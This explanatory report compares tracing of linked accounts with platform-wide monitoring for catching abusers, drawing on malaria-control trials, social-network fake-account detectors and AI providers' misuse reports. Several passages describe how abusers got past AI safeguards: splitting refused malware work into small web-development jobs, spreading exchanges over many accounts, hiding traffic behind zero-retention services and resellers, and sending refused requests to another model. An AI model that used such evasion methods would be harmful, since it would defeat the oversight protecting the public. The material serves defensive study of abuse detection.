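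*Reactive focal drug administration associated with decreased malaria transmission* (Bridges, Miller and colleagues, 2022) found no difference in the number of malaria cases at clinics in Zambia. A survey of 6,276 children after the trial found only 16 infections, nine of them in the areas where teams treated everyone. Antibody tests showed a clearer difference because they also detect infections that have cleared. Bridges and colleagues call this evidence "compelling", but they had not measured antibodies before the trial, and the result was no longer significant when they left out certain clinic areas or antibodies.

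Steinhardt and colleagues pooled the Namibian, Eswatini and Zambian results for malaria cases. Areas that tested first had 1.30 times as many cases as areas that treated everyone (interval 0.94 to 1.79). *Evaluating programmatic reactive focal drug administration impact on malaria incidence* notes that the World Health Organization now recommends reactive treatment in areas close to eliminating malaria but rates the evidence as low-certainty.

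None of these trials shows that ordinary reactive case detection reduces malaria, because none compared it with doing nothing. Steinhardt and colleagues found no rigorous study of its effect on community transmission. They suspect the effect is very small, because in their pooled analysis of all six randomised trials, treating everyone near a case had only a slight effect, and testing people first probably does less. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is indirect.

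One of those six trials, described in *Moving from Malaria Burden Reduction toward Elimination*, also included treatment of whole communities. It divided 60 Zambian clinic areas between treating everyone, treating selected households, and usual care. Teams had to go out and test people in four rounds to find the households, so targeting reduced drug use but saved little searching. Infection fell from 31.3% to 8.4% across the study area within a year, whether or not people had received mass treatment, which made it hard to detect any benefit from either strategy.

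### Acting on a link without a test

The argument for treating everyone depends on how many infections the test misses and how many healthy people would also be treated. In the Namibian areas that tested people before treating them, 2.4% of people near a patient tested positive on a rapid test and 4.2% on a more sensitive laboratory test. If all the positive rapid tests were correct, they caught about 58% of infections.

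Let p be the share of linked people who are infected and s the share of infections that the test detects. Treating everyone reaches an extra p × (1 − s) infections per person, but it also treats 1 − p uninfected people. The number of uninfected people treated for each extra infection reached is therefore:

(1 − p) / (p × (1 − s))

The figure for Namibia is about 55. In Zambia, teams that treated everyone handed out 16 times as many courses of drugs as teams that tested first, although the teams that treated everyone enrolled fewer than half as many people.

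The same formula applies to a provider that bans linked accounts without reviewing them. In the earlier worked example, 148 of 1,148 linked accounts were abusive. If reviewers recognise 60% of abusive accounts, banning all 1,148 would catch about 59 abusive accounts that reviewers would have missed, but it would also ban 1,000 innocent ones, or about 17 for each extra abusive account. Of the 100 accounts that shared a payment card with a flagged account, 80 were abusive. Banning all 100 would remove fewer than one innocent account for each extra abusive account caught.

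Most healthy people who took the malaria drugs had no side effects, and they gained some protection, which may explain part of the benefit in the trials. A wrongly banned user gains nothing from the ban, so a provider that acts on weak links without a review has good reason to choose a milder measure, such as an identity check or closer monitoring.

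## Tests of linked-account detection on social platforms

Social networks have fought organised fake accounts for more than a decade, and some have let researchers publish how well their detection methods worked on live platforms. One method, graph ranking, starts from accounts the platform has already checked and spreads trust or suspicion to connected accounts. Another, lockstep detection, searches the whole platform for groups of accounts that do the same things at the same times.

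### Spreading trust through a friendship network

In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues describe SybilRank, a graph-ranking program that they tried on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. The name refers to a Sybil attack, which is an attack that uses many fake identities. The researchers assumed that fake accounts can easily befriend one another but that few real users accept their requests, so only a few friendships connect the fake accounts to the rest of the network.

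Staff checked four accounts in each of Tuenti's 595 user communities and chose the genuine ones as starting points. The program divided a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, every account passed its trust to its friends in equal parts. The program stopped after a few rounds, before much trust could reach fake accounts. It then divided each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts gained no advantage, and ranked all 11 million users by the result.

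The 2,000 accounts at the bottom of SybilRank's ranking were all fake. Reviewers then sampled 100 accounts from each block of 50,000, working upwards, and estimated that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Above that point the share dropped quickly to about 50% and then about 10%. In Tuenti's existing queue of user-reported accounts, about 5% were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff could find 180,000 fakes in 570 hours with SybilRank, compared with 10,300 hours through user reports, even if users reported all of them.

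If yield were all that mattered, Tuenti's reviewers should have continued well past the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts, because a 10% yield is still twice that of user reports. But finding a reported account may prevent more harm than finding a dormant fake, because the reported account has already bothered somebody. SybilRank's team checked a random sample of the whole network and learned how many fakes the ranking missed, but confidentiality rules kept them from publishing the figure.

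SybilRank differs from tracing because it starts from known good accounts, so it can expose a group before any member has been caught. Following friendships from a banned account would have worked less well, because the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts formed many separate clusters and a tracer who started in one would not have reached the others. On RenRen, a Chinese network, 70% of the fakes found in an earlier study had no friendship with another fake. Friendship links were more useful for finding fakes on Tuenti, which admitted people only by invitation, so every fake account had at least one friend.

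Newer graph methods use more than friendships. Íntegro also predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, and Boshmaf (2016) reports that its precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. A tenfold gain is impossible in the part of the ranking where 90% of accounts are fake, so it must come from higher in the ranking or from a time when SybilRank was doing worse. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents SybilEdge, which judges new Facebook accounts by whom they ask to be friends and how those people respond. It ranked a randomly chosen abusive account above a randomly chosen innocent one more than 90% of the time (an AUC above 0.9), compared with 50% for guessing.

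### Finding accounts that act in step

On Facebook, each account can Like a Page only once, so anyone who sells Likes needs many accounts and has to reuse them for different customers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that detects this reuse by looking for a group of accounts that all Liked the same set of Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling in a short period. The program starts from a random Like, then alternately adjusts the periods and the set of Pages to include more accounts, until the group stops growing. It repeats this from thousands of starting points.

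Beutel and colleagues' method limits the damage even from accounts it never flags. Facebook keeps its real thresholds secret, but in their example, 20 accounts, five Pages and one week are enough to raise suspicion. Under those thresholds, a seller with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four Pages, but could then add only about three Likes a day to any further Page without being caught.

Investigators examined 22 random clusters that CopyCatch had found, and all 22 involved deceit, though with a sample that small the true rate could be as low as about 85%. Only five of the clusters consisted of fake accounts. In 13, a malicious browser extension was Liking Pages from real people's accounts without their knowledge. Facebook removed some of the Likes and stopped the accounts from Liking Pages for a month. An AI provider has the same problem with stolen API keys, because accounts may be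 genuinely linked even though their owners have done nothing wrong.

Facebook later used a more general program called SynchroTrap, described in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014). SynchroTrap records each action as a user, a time and either an IP address or a target, such as the Page the user Liked. Two actions match if they have the same address or target and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The program calculates what share of two users' actions match, links pairs with a high share, and joins linked pairs into clusters. It discards clusters of fewer than 200 accounts.

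In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Also caught by earlier methods | Share of sampled accounts confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page Likes | 201 | 730,000 | 175,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 66,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | no earlier method | 100% |
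| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | no earlier method | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 12,000 | 100% |

Where earlier methods existed, they had missed 87% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found. They had missed 98% of those it found by comparing the IP addresses and times of logins, information that an AI provider also has. The paper does not report how many accounts the earlier methods caught and SynchroTrap missed, so these figures cannot show which found more accounts overall.

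SynchroTrap finds linked accounts through untargeted monitoring. Like Grab's method of grouping accounts by merchant, it needs no index case. Evidence that abusive accounts cluster therefore does not by itself justify tracing, because a provider can also search all its accounts for clusters.

An index case is more useful when the cluster is small. SynchroTrap would have discarded all the ten-account clusters in the earlier worked example. A provider could lower its minimum cluster size of 200 accounts, but small groups of innocent users often share an address and a schedule by chance. But if one of three accounts on an address has just been running a scam, the other two are worth checking. A provider can also combine the methods. Cao and colleagues suggest using the IP addresses, browser details and cookies from SynchroTrap's clusters to recognise later attacks.

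### How much similarity to expect by chance

Current research methods usually compare several traces at once and allow for how active each account is. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use retweets, hashtags and web links. For each kind of trace, they measure how similar two accounts are, giving more weight to rare items. They then estimate how similar accounts with the same activity levels as those two would be if everyone's items were shuffled at random. They multiply the resulting probabilities across the three traces, and across all of an account's partners, to get a score for ranking the accounts.

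The shuffling can distinguish between pairs of accounts with almost the same similarity score. In a Cuban influence operation, two pairs each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74 out of 1. Chance would produce a match that close less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. A provider could apply the same correction to IP addresses, since sharing an address with three other accounts is much stronger evidence of a link than sharing one with 30,000.

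The best version of Silva and colleagues' method had a mean AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations that Twitter had identified. It was almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation, but its AUC for one Iranian operation was 0.34, meaning it tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own. The method could rank only accounts with enough shared activity, which excluded half of the 9,822 accounts in the operations, or two-thirds if the largest operation is left out. About half of the ranked accounts belonged to operations, so on a platform where one account in a thousand is abusive, a far smaller share of the method's top-ranked accounts would be abusive.

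Detectors that learn from past campaigns can fail on new ones even when nobody is trying to evade them. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained detectors on one state's campaigns and tested them on another's. The detectors' F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most abusers and flags few others, fell from 0.84–0.92 to 0.52–0.55. Training a detector against simulated accounts that learned to evade it raised the score on unfamiliar states' campaigns to 0.81, compared with 0.62 for training on old campaigns alone. Tracing has an advantage here because a shared payment card is informative even if the provider has never seen that kind of abuse.

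### Adding up evidence against reused accounts

A group of accounts can manipulate a product's rating even if each account looks normal. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, examine the rating before the accounts. They measure how far a block of reviews departs from the product's usual pattern and subtract the departure expected by chance. They then score each account by adding up the results for all the blocks in which it took part, so an account that repeatedly takes part in distorted blocks gets a high score.

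To test this, Guo and colleagues took real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, changed six ratings in selected blocks of 30 to five stars, and assigned the changed reviews to invented accounts. They kept the ratings the same and varied only how often they reused each account:

| Reviews per invented account | AUC of the distortion score | AUC of simply counting reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
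| 2 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

When abusers use each account only once, there is nothing to add up and the method is no better than guessing. It improves steadily as they reuse accounts, but in this test counting reviews worked much better, because few real reviewers appeared more than once in the comparison. Guo and colleagues removed that clue by giving each invented account a counterpart with an identical review history in the unaltered data. The count was then useless, while the distortion score had an AUC of 0.744.

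The method did poorly in a more realistic search, with the invented accounts hidden among about 1.68 million real ones. An investigator who ranked accounts by distortion score would have to check 5,144 to find half of the invented ones, but only 907 by starting with the most active accounts. One reason may be that ordinary ratings drift over time. Unaltered later blocks departed from the expected pattern by 0.104 on average, while the planted reviews added only 0.076.

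The distortion score was more useful as a supplement. In a test that mixed two kinds of manipulation, combining it with a measure of which accounts repeatedly acted together raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.874. Guo and colleagues state that the method does not cover disposable accounts or accounts that nobody can link.

### When every message is different

Many older detectors look for copied text, which is easy to avoid with a language model. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that each message from a group of AI agents can look natural, leaving the coordination visible only in how overall opinion shifts.

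In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this weakens detection. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, then added campaigns of five to 20 invented channels. A language model wrote the invented channels' posts, which were mostly ordinary news comment with a few messages pushing the campaign's claim. Because the researchers had added the campaigns themselves, they knew which channels belonged to each one.

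| What the detector compares | Campaign that suits it | AUC | Change by the campaign | AUC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied messages | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the message | 0.36–0.53 |
| Time of posting | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Web links | All share a link | 1.00 | No link | no better than chance |
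| Meaning of the text | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vaguer post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meanings worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The AUC of 0.87–0.94 for the quiet campaigns is misleadingly high. On average, at most one of the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the harder of the two quiet campaigns, catching 80% of its channels meant also flagging 16.6% of ordinary ones. If one channel in a thousand belonged to a campaign, about 0.5% of the channels flagged at that setting would be campaign channels.

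The rate of false alarms also varied by type of channel. The detector wrongly flagged about 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Channels that repeat the same news sources resemble one another even when they aren't secretly coordinating.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test on a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary posts as well. Every detector failed, including the one that compared meanings, because the ordinary channels' posts were about 40 times as similar to one another as those on the real Telegram. AI providers could face the same problem, since their models write for all their users and two accounts with similar outputs may have nothing in common except the model.

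A provider has an advantage over Telegram because it can see the prompts. Someone who asks for 500 versions of a message has to describe the message, and that request may be easier to match across accounts than the 500 results. But an abuser can also use a language model to reword the requests.

### How researchers decide which accounts are abusive

Facebook's staff inspected samples of the accounts their programs had flagged. This method measures yield but not coverage, because it leaves out the accounts the programs did not flag. The measured yield would also be too high if the inspectors knew that an account belonged to a suspicious cluster and counted this against it.

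The studies of influence operations rely on lists of accounts that Twitter removed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that such lists are incomplete and over-represent the kinds of campaign that platforms already detect. If Twitter found those accounts by following links, testing a link-based method on them is circular.

Suppose 600 of a platform's 1,000 abusers are linked to one another and 400 are isolated. Investigators who work mainly by following links have found 500 of the linked abusers and 50 of the isolated ones. A new method catches 90% of linked abusers and none of the isolated ones. It finds 450 of the 550 abusers on the investigators' list, or 82%, but only 540 of all 1,000 abusers, or 54%.

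The way test data is prepared can also inflate results. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) used 26 sets of labelled accounts but kept only tweets with hashtags, web links or retweets that at least two users had in common. This filter removes accounts that leave no shared traces, which are the ones a linking method would miss. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that choosing innocent accounts at random inflates results too, and recommends comparing bots with people who post just as often.

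A detector trained on known attacks cannot detect the ones that the platform missed when it labelled the data, as Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*. Language models can label accounts faster, but they have their own biases. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, cite evidence that some models label too little content as abusive, while models with more safety training label too much.

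Some errors make linking look worse than it is. If the comparison group includes an abuser whom the platform never caught, correctly detecting that abuser counts as a false alarm. Planting known abusers, as in the Amazon and Telegram tests, avoids both problems, but the result then depends on how closely the invented abusers resemble real ones.

### What carries over to an AI provider

AI providers lack much of the evidence these methods use. Their customers do not befriend or follow one another, so SybilRank would have no network to analyze. Providers also have no public Pages or ratings for abusers to target together. The nearest equivalent may be a victim's name or a fraudulent web address that appears in several users' prompts. Outside researchers can study public posts on social platforms, but they cannot check an AI provider's results against its users' private conversations.

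Providers have login times, IP addresses and device details, which SynchroTrap could use almost unchanged. They also have payment records for paying customers. But many innocent businesses run automated jobs at the same hour every night, often from the same cloud company's addresses, and a program like SynchroTrap could mistake them for a coordinated campaign.

AI abusers may also use smaller groups of accounts than sellers of Likes do. Each Like on a page has to come from a different account, but an AI abuser can generate a thousand scam messages from one account and needs others mainly to get around usage limits or continue after a ban. If most operators have only a handful of accounts each, a search for large groups of accounts that act together will miss them, and reviewers will need an index case to know which small groups to check.

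## What monitoring of all traffic finds at AI providers

Monitoring supplies many of the index cases from which tracing starts, and its review queue is the baseline that tracing has to outperform. The public evidence on how well monitoring works at AI providers is mostly ban totals, a 2024 research paper and a few accounts of investigations.

### Classifiers, probes and human review

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are versions of its Claude model, prompted or trained to recognise specific kinds of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. Anthropic also compares a hash (digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image with a database of known child abuse images. Other checks run later on stored conversations, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists this offline monitoring as a separate safeguard against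 chemical and biological weapons.

Probes check a model's internal calculations, rather than its text, for signs of misuse. The model does those calculations anyway, so a probe can take much less extra computation than having a second model read the conversation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has extended its probes to cover the behaviour of high-risk hackers, but does not give the number of accounts the probes have caught.

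OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists a similar mix of classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists, along with user reports. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then assess flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. When they ban someone, they may also ban that person's other accounts. Some tracing is therefore part of ordinary monitoring, and a total of all bans can include accounts found by either method.

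### What the ban counts leave out

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. According to Anthropic, the total was 690,000 for the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million for the second half. In the first half of 2026 it was 11.4 million, almost eight times the total for the previous six months.

Part of the rise could come from a broader definition of bans. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The latest total may therefore include many people whose only violation was connecting from an unsupported country.

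Anthropic does not break down its total of banned accounts by reason or by how it found them. The total counts accounts rather than people, so an operator who opens 1,000 accounts and has them all banned adds 1,000 to it. A rise could mean more abuse, better detection, or the same abusers coming back more often. The total also doesn't measure what share of abusive accounts Anthropic finds.

Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals, compared with 4% in the second half of 2024. Those reversals were only 0.4% of all bans, but most banned users never appealed. People who run automated accounts have little reason to appeal, and some innocent users probably gave up. The true error rate could be well above 0.4%, though it is probably below 11%, since people with a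 good case are more likely to appeal.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has no comparable total, only figures for government requests and child safety. OpenAI also publishes its moderation actions under EU law, but these are not a count of accounts. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, one piece of content can lead to several actions, and warnings appear in the data as suspensions.

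Anthropic does break down its figures by detection method for child abuse material. Of the 15,079 reports it made to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier that recognises new ones, which matching cannot find. A similar breakdown for banned accounts, with tracing as one of the methods, would show how much tracing adds.

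### Clio and grouping by meaning

A classifier looks for kinds of abuse that its designers already know about. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that Anthropic built to find kinds they don't know about. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. The program converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the closest ones using a standard clustering method. A model then titles and summarizes each group, and analysts browse the groups instead of reading the conversations.

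In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the subject categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards groups with few accounts and removes summaries that contain private information. Anthropic drops both protections for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can connect the results to individual accounts.

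Clio found a group of many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and banned them. Another group of accounts had all used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play. Clio also found heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

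None of these discoveries required an already detected incident. Clio groups conversations by content, much as Facebook's SynchroTrap grouped accounts by the timing of their logins. But many unrelated marketers ask for search keywords, so a group of similar requests is only a lead, and staff still had to establish that the accounts were linked. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many accounts were banned or how many suspicious groups proved innocent, so the three cases show that grouping can expose coordinated abuse, but not how much it finds or how often it is wrong.

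Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's classifiers. They had a model rate a random sample of conversations for signs of harm, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags in each group. The ratings and flags mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison cannot reveal abuse that both the model and the classifiers missed.

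Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is poor at finding rare abuse. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a consultant in Mali who used a single subscription to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Tracing linked accounts would not find an isolated account like that either, because it has no links to follow.

Anthropic has since added safeguards to its most capable models that block requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive, according to Guru and colleagues. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries. Such weaknesses are a good reason to limit who can see Clio's safety version, which runs without two of the privacy protections.

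### The 832 accounts banned for hacking

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. Guru and colleagues do not report how many accounts each route found, which is the number needed to compare tracing with monitoring.

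Even with that number, the comparison would be incomplete, because an investigation may not involve tracing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as ways cases reach its investigators. Anthropic would have to separate accounts found through a link to another account from those found through a tip. To calculate a yield, it would also need the number of innocent accounts that investigators checked.

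The 832 accounts are not a representative sample either. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes them as a subset of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because there was enough detail to analyse the attackers' techniques. An account that investigators had studied for weeks would leave far more to analyse than one that a classifier blocked at its first request. The share found by investigation is therefore probably higher in this sample than among all accounts banned for hacking.

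The sample does show that a monitoring system should look for users moving through networks they have already broken into. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for this, while 560 sought help with writing malware. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4 on Guru and colleagues' 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

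An espionage campaign with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 attack techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign's operators stood out because they had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Ranking accounts for review by the number of suspicious techniques would have put this campaign among the medium-risk accounts. The risk scores draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so they cannot serve as an independent test of whether those classifiers catch the most dangerous users.

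### A sweep of one risk group

Providers also screen groups they consider risky. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could help develop either a treatment or a weapon. OpenAI's EU filing for 2024 describes a search by type of harm rather than by institution, in which investigators looked for users trying to defraud people.

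Anthropic does not say how many accounts the sweep covered or how many of the 35 efforts caused concern, so the sweep's yield cannot be compared with that of tracing. Dual-use work is also a poor definition of a case, because much ordinary research on viruses has dual-use potential and a sweep of virologists in friendly countries would find it too. Without that comparison, the sweep cannot show whether biologists at these institutions were a riskier group than other biologists.

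The sweep's coverage of the group is also unknown. Malaria teams can usually find forest workers by asking who works in the forest, but people in Anthropic's risk group had reasons to hide. One bird flu researcher connected from an unsupported country through an American server, using a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username. A sweep by institution can include such a person only if something else reveals the institution, such as a grant application that names the laboratory.

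### Harm that no single exchange shows

Some abuse looks harmless in every exchange. Anthropic found a Chinese studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that advertised their members as human. A classifier that read one exchange at a time had little to flag, because the studio's standing instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

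Abusers can also divide up a harmful task. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small web-development jobs.

Adding up weak signs over time can expose some of these users. For example, a warning sign might appear in 5% of an abuser's exchanges and 1% of everyone else's, on a service where one account in 1,000 is abusive. If reviewers opened an account each time the sign appeared, about one review in 200 would find an abuser. If they waited for at least five signs in 100 exchanges, 14% of the accounts they opened would be abusive, and they would catch 56% of the abusers. In practice, a smaller share of reviews would find abusers because some innocent users, such as security researchers, would show the sign repeatedly.

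This method fails if the abuser spreads the 100 exchanges over 16 accounts. Each account then has about six exchanges and roughly a one-in-four chance of showing the sign even once, so almost none would show it five times. The Iranian developer similarly used free accounts in 16 separate organisations. If reviewers could link the accounts, they could add up the signs across all of them. Tracing can therefore make monitoring more sensitive, as well as find accounts that monitoring missed.

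### Traffic that monitoring does not reach

Reviewers cannot combine signs from conversations the provider has not kept. In the case that began with one blocked request, Anthropic found a platform for life scientists that used a zero-data-retention service to hide the scientists' work. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's 30-day minimum retention period closes this gap only for its most capable models.

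Classifiers also allow some work by design. Anthropic intends its biological classifier to keep novices from building known weapons, so the classifier allowed most of the work of two researchers who were redesigning toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, using only older or smaller models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic believes its stronger safeguards pushed the researcher towards those models, which gave mostly clerical help.

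Sometimes a provider does not run its classifiers on part of its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models through those platforms. The classifiers could not have detected any biological misuse there, and measuring their yield on the rest of the traffic would not have revealed the gap.

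## What AI providers found when they traced accounts

Tracing can find only as many accounts as an operator has, and that number varies widely among AI abusers. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes networks of thousands of accounts, as well as large operations that one person ran from a single subscription.

### Networks of thousands of accounts

The biggest networks of accounts were used for distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Secretly distilling a competitor's model takes a huge number of questions and answers, so it usually requires many accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation mostly reached it through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys.

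| Operation | Accounts | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, distillation | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 customer requests relayed in ten days |
| Alibaba, distillation | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak, from over 3,500 accounts |
| Xiaomi, distillation | over 1,500 | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days |
| Zhipu, distillation | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in ten days |
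| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | One man, who switched between accounts to avoid usage limits and detection |
| Iranian surveillance | 16 | Two units that used the same case-management system |
| Iranian malware | 16 | Free accounts, each in its own one-person organisation |
| Russian drone software | 9 | Eight used only for ordinary freelance work |
| Russian state media | 4 | Individuals writing for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT |
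| Malian surveillance platform | 1 | One consultant |

The four distillation campaigns make up more than 99% of the accounts in the table but only four of its ten operations. An account picked at random would almost certainly be linked to hundreds or thousands of others, even though most of the operations had only a handful of linked accounts to find, or none. A provider could therefore remove nearly all the abusive accounts by tracing and still leave most of the operations running, including the drone project.

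Some of the accounts in the large networks were probably hard to spot individually. If Moonshot's requests were spread evenly, each account sent about six a day, which is no more than an ordinary customer might send. The figure for Zhipu is about 280 a day, and for Alibaba at its peak about 860. A limit on volume might catch Zhipu's accounts without any tracing, but it would miss Moonshot's. (Moonshot's accounts may have been busier than this, since Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July.)

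The counts cover the proxy networks the companies used, which may also have had other customers. Some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, so the same account could belong to more than one campaign. Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs it used to make its attributions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used for more than 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if dividing up a workload. Request metadata led investigators to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Investigators also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published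 product plans.

Moonshot's campaign involved "hundreds" of accounts in the February report and 5,380 in the September one. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have counted the whole proxy network the second time.

Individual prompts often looked harmless. One typical prompt was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A program like Facebook's SynchroTrap could find that pattern without starting from a known bad account, and Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. Anthropic does not say whether it found these campaigns with such tools or by tracing links from a banned account, so we can't tell from them which method works better.

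### Small groups and single accounts

The 16 Iranian surveillance accounts belonged to two units that Anthropic associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit analysed social media posts and built a web interface for a surveillance database. The other built hacking tools, including a browser extension that posed as a guide to prayer times and collected people's identities. The units apparently shared no code or staff, but both fed information into a central system called Arman, which held files on the people they watched. A reviewer looking only for shared payment cards or devices could have missed the connection between the units.

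Another group promoted an exiled Iranian opposition movement, and at least four of its members worked for the movement's media outlets. The group's accounts shared no infrastructure. They were linked mainly because they all used the same AI agent, built on Claude, and applied the same instructions, including the same lists of banned words and approved sources.

In at least ten other cases, Anthropic mentions only one account. Some of those accounts supported large networks elsewhere. A French advertising agency used one to write for about 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake X accounts promoted those sites. A Turkish company used another to build and run a platform that targeted Malaysian voters with about a thousand fake X accounts. In either case, X could have traced hundreds of linked accounts, while Anthropic had only one to work from.

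OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on harassment campaigns against dissidents. The reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models that the staff ran on their own computers. OpenAI banned one account. The rest of the operation was real and well organised, but little of it seems to have used ChatGPT, so OpenAI had little to trace.

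A count of one account is a minimum, because the operator may have had others that investigators failed to connect. Readers could not tell from the published case whether there were any.

### From a blocked request to a platform

The most complete description of a trace covers the one that exposed the life scientists' platform. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked someone who wanted help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project aimed to find mutations that make the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system, and to engineer those mutations into the virus.

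The classifier had blocked all the exchanges about the application, but Anthropic's staff investigated further because the application named a military research institute as the site of the work. They found that the request would normally have gone through the platform, which served dozens of researchers, many of them virologists at civilian and military institutions.

The platform's zero-retention service hid its customers' work, but Anthropic could see the platform developers' own use of Claude, which went through unofficial resellers and accounts with invented identities. This activity included code for sending requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, helped partners take down the relay networks, and informed the other AI companies affected.

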